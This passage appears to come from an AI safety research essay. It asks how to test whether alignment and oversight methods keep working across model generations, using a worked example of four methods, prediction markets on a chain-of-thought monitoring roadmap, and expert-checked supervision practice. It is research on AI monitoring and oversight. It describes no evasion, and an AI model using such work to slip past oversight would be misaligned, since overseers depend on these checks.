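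They see two ways to train agents for the rest. The first is to train them on tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of honesty tests, and rely on the skill to generalise. The second, scalable oversight, breaks a hard question into parts that people can judge. They think neither is ready, because nobody can yet justify confidence that the skill will generalise, and existing methods for scalable oversight do not handle evidence with shared errors well.

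### Predicting the next generation

Researchers can test whether judgment transfers for failures they can measure. They would record predictions while only generation N exists, then score them against generation N + 1. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict the new failures in one generation from information available about the previous one, using past generations as training examples.

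The same design could test judgment about methods. Suppose four methods close these shares of the gap:

| Method | Generation N | Generation N + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 45% |
| C | 40% | 35% |
| D | 10% | 5% |

A team that carries only its best method forward will learn that A still works, but not that B and C are now better. Testing all four methods shows that only four of the six pairs kept their order and that choosing A lost 15 points. The test should also include some methods that seemed useless on generation N, because they may address failures that had not yet appeared.

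A useful judge has to do better than simply predicting that the old results will repeat. In the example, that prediction would rank A first. A judge that had recorded B as the likely winner, with a reason, would have shown some foresight. One success would still prove little, because the same change in the models affects all the methods. Testing a hundred methods on one new generation is closer to observing drift once than a hundred times, so the judge's record would have to cover several generations.

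Researchers could build part of that record from old models if the judge's training text predates the results. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier knowledge cutoffs, which leaves more finished research whose results the models have not seen.

Some researchers already let others forecast whether their assumptions will hold. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) invites readers to take part in prediction markets on the assumptions behind its choice of directions. Such a market can signal that an assumption is failing, but it does not measure how well the methods work, and they may fail even if the assumption holds.

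Researchers cannot score their predictions from one model generation to the next on questions that nobody can answer for the new model either. For such questions, Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on problems that an expert can check but a non-expert cannot. Non-experts would supervise the AI system's work, and the expert's answer would show what they had missed. This would test the supervision method against known answers, but the gap between a non-expert and an expert may be a poor guide to the gap between an expert and a far more capable AI system.
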